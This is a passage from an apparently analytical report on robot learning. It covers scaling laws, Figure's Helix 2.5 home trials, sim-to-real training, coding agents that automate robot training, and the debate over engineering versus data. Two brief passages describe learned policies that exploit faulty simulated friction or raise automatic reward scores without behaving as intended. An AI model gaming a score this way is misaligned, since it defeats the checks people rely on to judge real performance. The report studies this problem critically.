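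Walking suits this method because a foot usually meets one broad surface, and the next step can make up for a slightly bad one. Randomising friction works less well for the glass, because a policy that must hold the wettest glass will squeeze every glass hard, including thin ones that could break. Sensing when the glass starts to slip could help, but many robots have no good sense of touch.

### What the scaling laws measure

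Language-model developers were willing to spend billions partly because they could predict what extra data would buy. The usual form of a scaling law for data is

error = (*A* ÷ amount of data)^*α*

where *A* is a constant and *α* determines how quickly the error falls. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^−*α*. An early study of language models put *α* at about 0.095, so a doubling cut the error by about 6%. The error here is a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token.

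For a robot, the equivalent is the error in predicting the next recorded movement, but buyers care about how often the robot finishes the job in a place it has never seen. A robot can have a low average error and still fail often. Most of a recording shows the arm moving through the air, which is easy to predict, while success may depend on a few moments of contact that contribute little to the average.

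Sartor and Thompson tried to measure success directly. They collected 327 papers on robot models and on LLMs used in robotics, and found that 13% compared different amounts of data, model sizes or computing power. Success rates generally improved along a power law, and faster than language models improve. This was a useful first survey, but its curves are less reliable than the number of papers suggests. They accepted comparisons with as few as three data points, and a power law with an added constant has three adjustable numbers, so it can fit almost any three points that level off. All the results on computing power came from one paper. The comparison with language models is also loose, because the language exponents they list describe prediction error, not success rates.

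Later work has used far more data, mostly recorded from people. Nvidia's EgoScale project expanded its human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, tracking wrists and fingers in three dimensions. Each doubling reduced prediction error on examples held back from training by about the same amount, and the team found that lower error went with greater success on physical robots. Generalist had claimed a scaling law for its GEN-0 model in 2025, and Figure claimed one in September 2026.

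| Study | What grew | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues (2024) | Objects and places in the training data for one task | Performance with new objects and in new places |
| Sartor and Thompson (2024) | Data, model size or computing power, depending on the paper | Success rate, often without a test in new places |
| GEN-0 (2025) | Data, model size and computing power | Performance on later tasks |
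| Physical Intelligence (2025) | Variety of robot data, with human video added | Performance in situations seen only in human video |
| EgoScale (2026) | Human video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Prediction error |
| Helix 2.5 (2026) | Human video, over an eightfold range | Error in predicting the robot's next movement |

Lin and colleagues' result is the closest to what a home robot needs, and their exponents were large, between 0.446 and 0.844. At those values, doubling the variety of places or objects would remove 27 to 44% of the remaining shortfall. But each policy performed only one task, so we can't tell from the law how much data a robot needs to learn many tasks at once.

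### Thirty rented homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure published its report *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Figure's founder, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots to do chores without collecting any data there first.

"Zero-shot" here means only that the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. Figure trained a network on Index, then adapted it separately to each of three chores with recordings from other places. It compared this with an identical network trained on the same chore recordings without Index. A whole attempt counted as a failure if the robot missed a single toy, exceeded a time limit or needed a safety intervention. 박 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, gives the counts.

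| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

This is strong evidence that human video can teach a humanoid something useful about unfamiliar homes. The gain is far too large to be due to chance, and it appears in all three chores. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, none of the chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the network was not simply learning from many bed-making videos.

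The result is weaker evidence that human video beats other kinds of pretraining. The comparison network started from random values, which made it easy to beat, since VLAs without a pretrained backbone also did badly in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A stronger test would have compared Helix 2.5 with a version trained on the same chore recordings but started from a pretrained VLM, as Figure's previous model, Helix 02, was. The result does show that a robot can manage these chores without a language model's knowledge of the web, which counts against the idea that better general models are the only way to get robots working in unfamiliar homes.

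Figure derived the scaling law from a separate experiment, in which it trained four networks on one, two, four and eight units of Index data while keeping the network size and later training fixed. The error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling. Figure used the smaller runs to forecast the error of the largest before starting it, and missed by 0.54% of the total change. This is better evidence than a curve fitted after all the runs were finished. But the experiment covers only three doublings of the amount of data, and the law predicts movement error rather than whether the robot finishes its chores. Figure tested success only with all of Index and with none of it, which is too few points to tell how success will grow with more data.

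### Does 56% mean that the robot can generalise?

极客公园 reports that two competitors objected almost immediately. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, said the numbers prove that imitation learning doesn't generalise at all, because a system that generalises would work everywhere, every time.

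Ensslen's standard is too strict to be informative. A robot that fails four times in ten in its own laboratory isn't reliable there either, and calling that a failure to generalise hides the cause. Comparing results in familiar and unfamiliar places would separate unreliability from failure to generalise. Figure did something close to this when it compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained on recordings from its test site. The two had similar success rates, although Helix 2.5 used half as much chore data. If that comparison is fair, unfamiliar surroundings explain only part of the 183 failures, and much of the rest is the ordinary unreliability that Zhao describes.

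A robot that clears all of about 14 toys in 40% of attempts gets each toy right about 94% of the time, assuming that success on one toy doesn't affect the others. To clear them all in 99% of attempts, it would have to cut its failures per toy nearly ninetyfold. If failures fell as quickly as the shortfall in Lin and colleagues' experiments, that would take between 200 and 23,000 times as much variety in the data. No one has shown that failures would follow the same law here, but the width of the range suggests that curves of prediction error are a weak basis for forecasting reliability.

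Sunday Robotics reports 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes. Each attempt covered one garment, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row and succeeded 62% of the time. At Sunday's rate, four consecutive successes would happen about 96% of the time. The settings and fabrics differed, so this mainly shows that learned policies can become very reliable at a narrower job.

The robot was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold the four towels in Figure's video, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). The reporter for 极客公园 thought the rented homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. A home with a dog, poor lighting and a floor covered in cables would be a tougher test.

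Figure is betting that scale will fix most of this. It says it is limited largely by data and computing power, and has initially committed $3.5 billion to computing. The first machines are due in the second half of 2027.

### Vedder's route through simulation

Vedder doubts that imitation will be enough, however much data companies collect. He bases his argument, published in November 2026, on the history of language models. Developers first trained them to imitate web text, then to imitate carefully chosen examples. The resulting models were fluent but confidently wrong, because imitation rewards plausible guesses. They also confused cause and effect, treating their own earlier mistakes as evidence. Reinforcement learning reduced both problems by scoring the final answer, which favored models that could recover from errors.

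Robot models have similar faults. If people in the training data close their hand whenever the wrist stops moving, a policy might learn to close its gripper whenever its own wrist stops, even on empty air. Developers now repair such errors with DAgger, in which they run the policy on the robot, have a person supply the correct movement where it goes wrong, and add the corrections to the training data. Vedder considers it untenable to do this for every new task.

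He therefore wants reinforcement learning to follow imitation, and he is highly confident that it will use what he calls "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real". Developers would copy real scenes into a conventional physics simulator, let the policy practise there, and then return it to the physical robot. In simulation, thousands of copies can practise at once, and nobody has to clean up after failed attempts.

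Figure's results fit the first half of this story quite well. Imitating people let the robot work in unfamiliar homes, but it still failed 44% of the time, roughly where Vedder would expect imitation to stall. The results don't show that imitation has stalled, because Figure hasn't yet tried a hundred times more data.

The simulator is the weakest part of the plan. When an LLM practises mathematics, a correct answer in training is also correct in use, but a grasp that works on a simulated glass may fail on a real one, for the reasons Goldberg gives. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it strengthens whatever raises the score, including a grip that works only because the simulated friction is wrong. More practice would then improve the policy's performance in simulation without making it better at handling real dishes. Starting from a copy of a real scene helps place the furniture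 correctly but doesn't reveal how slippery each plate is.

Training in simulation has had partial successes. VideoManip uses simulation to turn one video into many training examples, and its policies worked on a physical hand. The small coding model that Fu and colleagues trained in simulation also transferred well, though only because other software handled the perception and movement. Vedder's recipe therefore looks plausible for walking and for picking up solid objects that tolerate a firm grip. It is much further from working with cloth, liquids and tight fits. A developer could test the recipe on these harder tasks by training a policy in simulation, measuring it on a physical robot, and checking whether ten times as much simulated practice reduces the robot's failures.

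## Can language models speed up robotics without controlling robots?

Vedder's recipe requires somebody to recreate real scenes in a simulator, write the reward function used to train the policy, and work out why the trained policy fails on a physical robot. A language model can do much of this without controlling the robot. It can also write controllers, label video and suggest new training methods.

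By late 2026, coding agents had made parts of this work much faster. In a few studies, they also sharply reduced the robot time needed to learn a task. But those studies mostly covered single tasks in laboratories, so they don't show that a language model can replace the varied data a robot needs to work in unfamiliar homes.

### Getting around the data shortage

Amelia Michael thinks frontier models rarely improve robot models today but argues that this could change abruptly. A sufficiently capable model might work out how real objects slide and bend, then build simulators so accurate that policies trained in them would need no further robot data. It might infer the movements missing from existing videos, which would make a huge stock of footage usable. Or it might invent much better training methods.

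In each case, robot makers would skip the slow collection of recordings, so anyone extrapolating from current robot trends would underestimate how quickly robots could improve. Michael imagines a robotics lab using a newly released frontier model to build a hyperrealistic simulator and train a highly capable robot model almost immediately.

She considers this uncertain. Robots may need data that people can only collect through tedious work such as teleoperation. When she wrote, coding agents were very useful in neighbouring fields but had not yet dramatically accelerated robotics, which she took as possible evidence that physical data was the obstacle. Ordinary scaling of VLAs might also produce very good robots first, which would make help from frontier models largely irrelevant.

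The argument depends on how much a model can work out about the physical world from information already stored on computers. A model can easily look up the typical weight of a plate, but not whether the plate in front of the robot is wet.

### Fetching a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a language model helps people program a robot. In August 2025 the company randomly split eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with a hand controller and then with software they wrote themselves.

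The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and reading the sensors. The other team believed incorrect advice online and abandoned the easiest connection method until the organisers gave them a hint.

Claude didn't help with everything. The team without it was quicker to write a control program and to track the robot's position. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it a distraction, and neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. With only two teams, a single mistake by either team could explain much of the difference. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so they may have been unusually slow without it.

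The follow-up, *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), had Claude Opus 4.7 write the software alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it had taken 361.

These ratios are large partly because the people were beginners. An engineer who had connected to the same robot before would also have taken less than 181 minutes. Still, Toropov reports that one engineer and GPT-6 Astra did months of robot programming in a couple of evenings, which suggests that professionals save time too.

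Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but controlled the push poorly. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so the robot was physically capable of the task. The hard part was watching how the ball responded to each nudge and correcting the next one. Claude had a large advantage in connecting equipment and writing routine software, but not yet in the step that depended most on physical feedback.

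### Writing the score

The score in reinforcement learning comes from a formula called a reward function. To train a robot to lift a box, an engineer might give points for moving the gripper closer and for raising the box, and subtract points for jerky movement. Finding terms and weights that produce the right behaviour can take an expert many attempts.

In 2023, Nvidia's Eureka used a language model to write reward functions for simulated robots. The model read the simulator's code and wrote 16 candidates per round. Eureka trained a policy with each one, then gave the model the training statistics so that it could write better candidates. Across 29 simulated environments and ten robot bodies, Eureka's reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks, according to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026).

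This was good evidence that a language model could take over a skilled part of robot training. But people had already built the simulated tasks and decided how to measure success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls it a serious limitation that Eureka couldn't define good performance for itself. Agents have since taken on more of this work. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra builds the environment and the evaluator before it designs the reward.

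A reward that works in simulation can still be useless on a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of coding agents for robots, gives an example from DrEureka, a 2024 successor to Eureka. With a reward that Eureka had found purely in simulation, a physical robot dog didn't walk at all. DrEureka told the language model to consider safety and had it choose the ranges over which friction and other properties varied in training. With DrEureka's best policy, the dog walked at 1.83 metres a second, compared with 1.32 with a human-designed one.

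The language model's general knowledge wasn't enough to choose those ranges. DrEureka first used an initial policy to find which physical values were suitable for training. Without that step, 15 of 16 sets of ranges gave jerky or unsafe movement on the physical robot. This is a problem for the strongest version of Michael's argument, although the language models of 2024 were much weaker than current ones.

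Automatic scoring also rewards policies that raise the score without moving naturally. In BIRD, a 2026 comparison of reward-writing methods, 9 of 67 policies for humanoid walking and crawling exceeded 75% of the reference reward. Two human raters judged all nine unnatural, so an agent that picked the highest score would have kept a policy that a person would reject.

### Automating the whole training job

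In *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents wrote the simulated task, the reward and the training code. For a simple cube-pushing task, this took about 44 minutes and cost $71. The same language model without HARBOR's checks, stored advice and parallel trials took 186 minutes, cost $182 and failed more often. The team says engineers often spend days to weeks setting up a new task.

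Some of that speed came from human expertise. On a cube-stacking task, HARBOR's agents reached 88.5% success in simulation, while Eureka, given the same language model and amount of time, never succeeded. The HARBOR paper attributes its agents' success partly to advice that people had supplied about rewarding a long task in stages.

The results on physical robots were less impressive. The agents built four tasks (stacking cubes, putting an object in a drawer, lifting a box and grasping with a robotic hand) in each of four simulators, and the team tested each resulting policy ten times on a physical robot.

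| Simulator | Average success in simulation | Successes on physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| IsaacLab | 95% | 28 of 40 |
| Genesis | 91% | 25 of 40 |
| ManiSkill | 88% | 25 of 40 |
| MJLab | 34% | 3 of 40 |

The sim-to-real gap remained with every simulator. One MJLab policy lifted the box in every simulated attempt but in only two of ten physical ones. People supplied recordings of the physical robots to help calibrate the simulators, gave feedback on the training ranges, and did the engineering needed to run the policies.

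Code that runs without errors may still teach a robot nothing. In another 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote training environments that ran properly in nine of ten attempts on each of three tasks, but none of them produced a successful policy. Most of the models that Berman and colleagues tested also did worse on simple control problems when they trained a policy than when they wrote a controller directly. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), which describes an agent improving a simulated robot dog's walking, calls the job a mixture of research and engineering triage.

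### Building a place to practise

Video2World most directly tests Michael's hope for simulators and existing video. It has coding agents watch a video and write a working simulator of the scene. The best agent achieved 25.5% task success on 222 examples, compared with 58.8% for a reference that people helped build with extra information. The agents were therefore far from turning ordinary video into simulators reliable enough for training.

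Language models may not need very accurate simulators. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a picture of a robot's workspace, a written list of the objects and a library of 3D shapes. The agent built a rough simulator and invented tasks that exposed its own weaknesses. It used these tasks to develop a "toolbox" of code for seeing and moving, along with notes on what usually fails.

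The agent then had five trials per task on the physical robot, about ten minutes in all. After each failure, it corrected the simulator and tried several fixes there before using the robot again. The finished system succeeded in 26 of 30 physical attempts: all ten at putting four plates in a box, eight of ten at folding a towel in half, and eight of ten at scanning and packing two objects. The best alternative learned only from physical trials, with the same limit of five, and succeeded in 3 of 30.

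Those few trials mattered a great deal. In a separate test, a different simulator stood in for the physical robot. The toolbox almost never worked there at first, but it improved sharply after one trial and one repair. Replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised success in this kind of test from 67% to 82%. A better general model therefore improved robot performance without anyone training a new robot model.

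Easier tasks may need no physical practice. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), one agent refined a robot program in simulation while another looked for changes to the scene that would break it. The program then succeeded on a physical arm in every attempt at the original task, and in 85% of attempts when the testers changed the conditions. Programs refined by a single agent succeeded in 40% of attempts at the original task and in none under the changed conditions.

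The PyRUA-DataFarm project comes closest to replacing teleoperation. According to Li, Luo and colleagues, its agent rebuilt each task in simulation from one recording of the physical robot and wrote a program to perform it. A video model then made the simulated runs look like camera footage. On five two-armed tasks, π0.5 policies trained on 100 of these artificial episodes succeeded in 93 of 100 physical trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on 100 teleoperated episodes. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light, the scores were 87 and 46.

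Only the difference under familiar conditions is small enough to be partly luck. Setting up a task costs $21 and each further episode costs 80 cents, so 100 episodes would cost about $100. However, π0.5 had already learned from a large body of robot recordings. The agent replaced the new demonstrations for each task, but nobody knows whether it could have replaced those earlier recordings too.

These results weaken Michael's caveat about coding agents, at least for individual tasks, and give some support to her warning about extrapolation. If a robot can learn to fold a towel from ten minutes of physical practice, multiplying today's hours of demonstrations by the number of household jobs could greatly overstate the data it needs. But SimEX learned at one workstation, with a person resetting the scene after each trial, so its ten minutes don't show how long a robot would need to learn the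 same job for thousands of different homes.

### When the robots wait for the agents

Physical trials aren't always the slowest part. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) let coding agents run research on physical robots. People first helped set up each task, including safety limits, an automatic way to reset the scene, and a check for success based on a few minutes of examples. The agents then read research papers, changed the training code, ran the robots and studied the failures without help.

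The resulting policies reached 99% success on tasks such as putting pins into four-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. Each attempt allowed up to eight retries, so the 99% figure measures eventual success. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time needed to learn to push a T-shaped block into position from about five hours to two.

Eight times as many robots gave only about 2.5 times the speed. The agents spent more time reading each other's work, and each robot stood idle for longer. Faster thinking by the agents would help immediately. But although all three agents tested had solved the block-pushing task in simulation, two failed on the physical version, where friction and the robot's own movements varied from trial to trial.

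There is little sign yet of the new training methods that Michael imagines. The biggest single improvement in ENPIRE's pin task, about 11 percentage points, came from adding an imitation term to reinforcement learning, a technique roboticists already knew. Another agent, RoboCoach, raised average success on four physical tasks to 68%, compared with 51% for reference policies prepared on the same budget. In one recorded run, it made engineering improvements such as using a larger network, more varied training images and different learning rates.

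### Ten times faster software

Suppose a robot project takes 100 days, with 60 days of software work and 40 of physical testing. If agents make the software work ten times faster and the testing doesn't change, the project takes

60 ÷ 10 + 40 = 46 days

and 100 ÷ 46 ≈ 2.2, so the whole project is about 2.2 times faster. Even if the software took no time at all, the project would be only 2.5 times faster. The 60–40 split is invented, and none of these studies measured how much agents shorten a whole project from the first idea to a working product.

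After the speed-up, physical testing takes 40 of the 46 days, so further gains have to come mainly from shortening it. If agents also halved the testing, the project would take 26 days and be about 3.8 times faster than it was originally. So SimEX's small number of robot trials matters more for Michael's argument than how quickly Claude connected to a robot dog.

Some testing is hard to cut, because a buyer needs evidence that the robot is reliable. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a company would need about 3,000 successes in a row. At two minutes per attempt, as in SimEX's trials, that would take one robot 100 hours, or ten robots ten hours. A more capable language model doesn't shorten this unless simulated tests become trustworthy enough to count as evidence.

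Someone or something also has to judge each attempt. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that people can't monitor the physical world as thoroughly as a digital one, which makes changes to a robot harder to verify. In a 2026 test of 13 VLM-based failure detectors, the best had a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing would give 50%. That is far too inaccurate to confirm a failure rate of one in 1,000. Whenever an agent changes the policy, the company has to repeat at least part of the test, because a fix for one kind of plate can make the robot worse at handling another.

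## Do consumer robots need only engineering progress?

A robot that does fewer jobs has fewer ways to go wrong, and its maker has less to retest after each change. This is part of the appeal of a home robot that does a few chores well without general control intelligence. On this view, engineers could build such a robot mostly from what they already know.

Robot vacuum cleaners have shown for more than twenty years that engineering progress alone can be enough for a single chore. The argument that it is enough for consumer robots in general gets weaker as the robot has to do more chores, and its supporters usually rely on recent AI as well.

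### The argument at its strongest

Buyers pay for finished chores, and a washing machine can do its chore without understanding clothes. A robot maker can likewise choose chores its robot can do and ask the owner to help a little, perhaps by keeping toys in one room. Standard methods can already detect many objects, plan paths and move arms.

The remaining problems are cost, durability, safety, integration and support. None requires a scientific discovery, but any of them can ruin a product. A home robot that picks up 500 things a day will close its gripper more than 900,000 times in five years. Safety depends heavily on weight and speed. A two-kilogram arm moving at half a metre a second carries a quarter of a joule of energy, while a 60-kilogram humanoid that topples releases roughly 500 joules.

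Integration matters even to people who build general robot models. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1*, written by the developers of one such model, says that better predictions improve the odds of success by some percentage, but a wrong coordinate frame or a minor hardware fault can make the robot's actions fail completely.

Electronic Design's *Successful Consumer Robots Must Close The Question-Answer Gap* comes close to the pure engineering view. A consumer robot has to do something people value, at a price that competes with doing the job without a robot. The article expresses confidence that engineers can program a robot for a given task if its sensors give unambiguous answers to every question it needs answered.

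A lot depends on that condition. The question of whether a robot is about to fall down the stairs has a clear answer, because a cheap sensor pointed at the floor can detect the drop. No such sensor can determine whether the object next to a plate belongs in the dishwasher, but a VLM often can, so robot makers can now get answers that engineers had no practical way to program. That makes the engineering view more plausible than it used to be, but only because AI has improved.

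### How far its supporters go

Aaron Edsinger left his job as Google's director of robotics to start Hello Robot, which makes a home robot that looks like a Roomba with an arm. He argues that simple robots can be more useful than complex humanoids and that safety is fundamentally a physics problem, according to Pushkin's *Building a robot people actually want*. But he also thinks the physical world is much harder for AI than language, so he doesn't consider the AI a solved problem.

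Jake Dyson, chief engineer of the appliance maker Dyson, supports a smaller part of the argument. In *A robot vacuum cleaner is much more energy efficient* (Ellis, 2026), he says that a robot vacuum cleaner uses less energy than a humanoid pushing an ordinary one, but he agrees with Elon Musk that humanoids will be in many homes within three years. In *Beyond the CES hype* (2026), Jason Corso, a computer-vision professor at the University of Michigan, recommends the driverless-car industry's methods as a model for home robots.

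Kyle Vogt gives the most detailed case for starting small. He co-founded the driverless-car company Cruise and now runs The Bot Company, which is developing a home robot. In Cheeky Pint's *The Bot Company founder and CEO Kyle Vogt on home robots*, he says he would begin with jobs such as collecting toys and bringing in parcels. He would leave dishes and laundry for later because people are particular about them, mistakes are expensive, and most of his customers already have machines that do the main part of the work.

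Vogt's team once tipped 49 toys onto a floor and told an early prototype to clean up. It took 30 minutes and missed one toy. By Vogt's account, everyone watching wanted to buy it. In its 30 rented homes, Figure counted an attempt as a failure if the robot missed even one toy, so Vogt's prototype would have failed.

Both ways of scoring make sense, but Vogt's is closer to what a parent would care about, since a floor with one toy on it is nearly as good as a clear one. Driverless cars have much less room for error. Vogt says they need five or six nines of reliability (99.999% or 99.9999%), and guesses that each extra nine takes ten times as much engineering. Taken literally, his guess implies that going from one nine to five would take 10,000 times the work. Choosing a chore that tolerates mistakes could therefore save a company more effort than any likely improvement in its software.

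Vogt's views still give little support to the claim that engineering alone is enough. He says a do-everything home robot was clearly impossible before LLMs and end-to-end neural networks, which turn sensor readings into movements without hand-designed steps in between. He also considers older robot software, which reconstructs the scene with laser scanners and plans every motion, too fragile for homes.

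His business plan helps explain why. Vogt says he would never pay for a machine that only picked up toys, and expects people to buy one robot that does many such small jobs. If each job needed its own program and took one team six months, a hundred jobs would take that team 50 years. Showing the robot each new job would take much less time. Narrower chores are easier to engineer, but a robot that does very few of them may not be worth buying.

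Brooks quotes the chief executive of Figure, who takes this reasoning further by contrasting millions of specialised robots with one humanoid that can do all their jobs.

### Selling robots to collect data

Goldberg wants to sell well-engineered robots now for the data they would collect, which is different from arguing that consumer robots need only engineering progress.

By good old-fashioned engineering, Goldberg means modular design, performance metrics, and step-by-step algorithms based on geometry and physics. One of his examples is the PID controller, which can hold a robot's joint at a target angle. It repeatedly calculates

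motor command = *a* × error + *b* × accumulated error + *c* × rate of change of error

The first term pushes the joint toward the target, the second removes any small persistent error, and the third slows the joint to prevent overshoot. An engineer can adjust *a*, *b* and *c* separately and, given a good model of the motor and its load, prove that the joint will settle. Nobody can check a network with billions of parameters in that way.

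Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose parcel sorters are his main example of the commercial loop. The founders started with a forgiving job. Parcels are mostly flat and smooth, so the arm can lift them with suction cups instead of gripping them with fingers. According to Ambi Robotics' *The Art of Grasping*, the team trained the gripping software in simulation, on harder problems than real parcels would pose. Inverse kinematics and motion planning handled much of the rest.

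Customers were willing to use the machines before they were perfect. Goldberg writes that they drop a parcel a few times an hour and a person helps out. His figures of 100 million parcels and 22 years of robot data imply about 500 parcels an hour, so three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4%.

Next, Ambi used the recordings to improve the software. In *PRIME-1*, Satish, Mahler and Goldberg describe a model trained on 20 million images from machines at work. It first learned to reconstruct one camera's image from another's, which requires a sense of depth but no human labels. The team then trained it further for two modules of the sorting system. Compared with Ambi's previous best model, its errors were 19% lower in measuring depth and 16% lower in predicting whether a grip would hold.

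The last step is to use the improved model for related jobs. Ambi moved from sorting parcels to stacking them, and by February 2026 it was selling four skills, including inspection and precise placement, for other companies' warehouse robots. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that those robots should provide more data.

This is good evidence that the loop can work inside a warehouse. Satish and colleagues report errors in depth and prediction, not drops, so their result doesn't prove that parcels fell less often. It also fits Goldberg's expectation that learning will gradually take over, since one broadly trained model beat two specialised ones inside a modular system.

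It is much less certain that progress in warehouses will carry over to kitchens. When Satish and colleagues pretrained the model on public images instead of Ambi's own, its depth error was 23% higher. The public collections are far smaller than Ambi's, which may explain part of the difference. But if models learn less from images taken outside the setting where they're used, parcel data may be less useful in a kitchen. Even after handling all those parcels, Ambi's robots can't reliably pick up objects of every shape, size and texture.

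The loop is also slow. Ambi gathered its 22 years of data in four years, and at that pace it would need about 18,000 years to close Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap. A much bigger fleet would help, but only if many customers wanted robots for many different jobs.

Competitors can collect varied data without selling any robots. Xiaomi trained a VLA on more than 100,000 hours of movements recorded without a particular robot, in over 1,700 settings that included homes and shops. That is about half of Ambi's total hours, but the data is far more varied. Ambi's advantage is that customers pay for the collection and the recordings include the robot's own failures. Collecting data from deployed robots is therefore a sensible way to improve a product, but not obviously the fastest way to build a general robot.

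### Looking before acting

MANIP, a framework from Goldberg's laboratory, is a more specific proposal for combining engineering with learning. It deals with long tasks in which the robot can't see everything it needs to. For instance, one strand of a tangled cable can hide another, and a wrong guess about the hidden strand's path can spoil every later step.

*Integrating Interactive Perception into Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Systems* (Yu, Sadjadpour and colleagues, 2024) divides the robot's skills into those that reduce uncertainty and those that do the task. The robot might move a strand to get a better view, then resume tracing the cable once the uncertainty is low enough. Engineers can write these skills by hand or train them, and can replace one without rebuilding the whole system.

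The researchers added MANIP to their existing cable-tracing system. In 120 trials on a physical robot, across four levels of difficulty, the largest improvement in tracing was 88%. Cable tracing is a narrow test, though. *Is Data all you need?* (Goldberg, 2024) also lists surgical suturing and bagging objects among MANIP's uses.

In a kitchen, a robot applying the same idea would lift a napkin to check for a phone before sweeping everything off the table. *From Passive Execution to Active Exploration* (2026) describes a similar system that updates its view of the scene after each small action, such as opening a drawer, and corrects earlier assumptions.

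General models also seem to benefit from checking between steps. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did better in RoboColiseum's tests when it got feedback on its movements. So checking between steps may outlast the hand-written skills around it.

### Data or models?

Goldberg also moderated a May 2025 debate, which *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) described in the journal *Science Robotics* that August. Animesh Garg, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data. Aude Billard, Leslie Kaelbling and Frank Park argued for models, meaning explicit descriptions of how the world works. The organisers assigned the sides, so the arguments are a better guide to the dispute than who made them.

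Tedrake had the best argument for data. His team trained a two-armed robot to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. According to MIT CSAIL, as the demonstrations covered more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously programmed by hand. This matters because no engineer can list everything that might go wrong with an apple, let alone in a kitchen. Rus added that physics works well in controlled settings but can't fully capture tasks like folding laundry. Garg argued that the field has to do a lot of empirical work before it can explain the results.

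On the other side, according to *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, Park argued that a robot that copes with 99-point-something percent of situations can still cause a catastrophe in the rest. Kaelbling likewise warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Billard objected that new recordings are wasted unless they contain new information. Park's objection is the strongest for a robot that handles knives, but it matters little for one that collects toys.

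Goldberg recalled a demonstration in which a lightweight robot that used no learning shaved the roboticist Sami Haddadin with a sharp razor. He jokingly proposed doing it with a data-driven robot the following year. The demonstration shows how much people will trust a well-modelled controller, but a single shave can't tell us how often the controller would fail.

A question from the audience made the two sides look less opposed. Synthetic training data comes from a simulator, and a conventional simulator is a model that people built from physics. A policy trained in one learns from data, but engineers chose the rules that generate that data.

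*Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a post on It Can Think by a roboticist who used to favour planning and modular methods, predicts that data will eventually solve robotics. It also predicts that modules will survive, but that developers will train them together and divide the work according to what data they have. The post attributes much of this shift towards data to cheaper hardware. A mobile kit with four arms now costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. If this explanation is right, an engineering advance made the data-driven approach practical.

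### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge into their systems. This helps at first, but then a general method that uses more computation outperforms those systems, as happened in chess and Go.

If the lesson holds for robots, hand-designed modules will work first, and large networks will later outperform them. There are already signs of this. Figure has replaced much of its hand-written code with a learned network, and in Toloka's test GPT-6 Astra did far better by directing the arm itself than by writing a conventional program.

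Goldberg asks when the lesson will take effect, without rejecting it. Sutton gives no date, and a company that sells a modular robot for ten years may do very well even if the design eventually becomes obsolete.

Scarce data is a more serious problem for Sutton's argument. A chess program can use extra computation to generate more experience by playing itself, because the computer applies the rules exactly. A robot washing glasses can get useful experience from extra computation only if the simulator models contact and friction accurately, or if the robot can learn from video. Progress on either would make the argument much stronger for robots.

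Goldberg also argues that movement is inherently harder to learn from data. He told 80,000 Hours that language is a one-dimensional string drawn from about 20,000 common words, whereas a hand can have 20 independent directions of movement. But counting possibilities doesn't show which is harder to learn. There are about 10^86 ways to string together 20 words from that vocabulary, and about 10^48 poses for a hand with 20 joints that can each take 256 positions. A movement consists of many poses, so the number of possible movements also grows quickly. In both cases, a network only has to learn the tiny fraction that makes sense.

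Engineers have a more lasting role in safety. A simple program can cap the force of a robot's arm whatever a learned policy outputs, and an engineer can test that cap separately. The cap doesn't prevent errors of judgment, such as putting a phone in the dishwasher. Consumer robots will probably run a learned policy inside hand-designed limits, and Sutton could still be right about most of their software.

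### Vacuum cleaners and driverless cars

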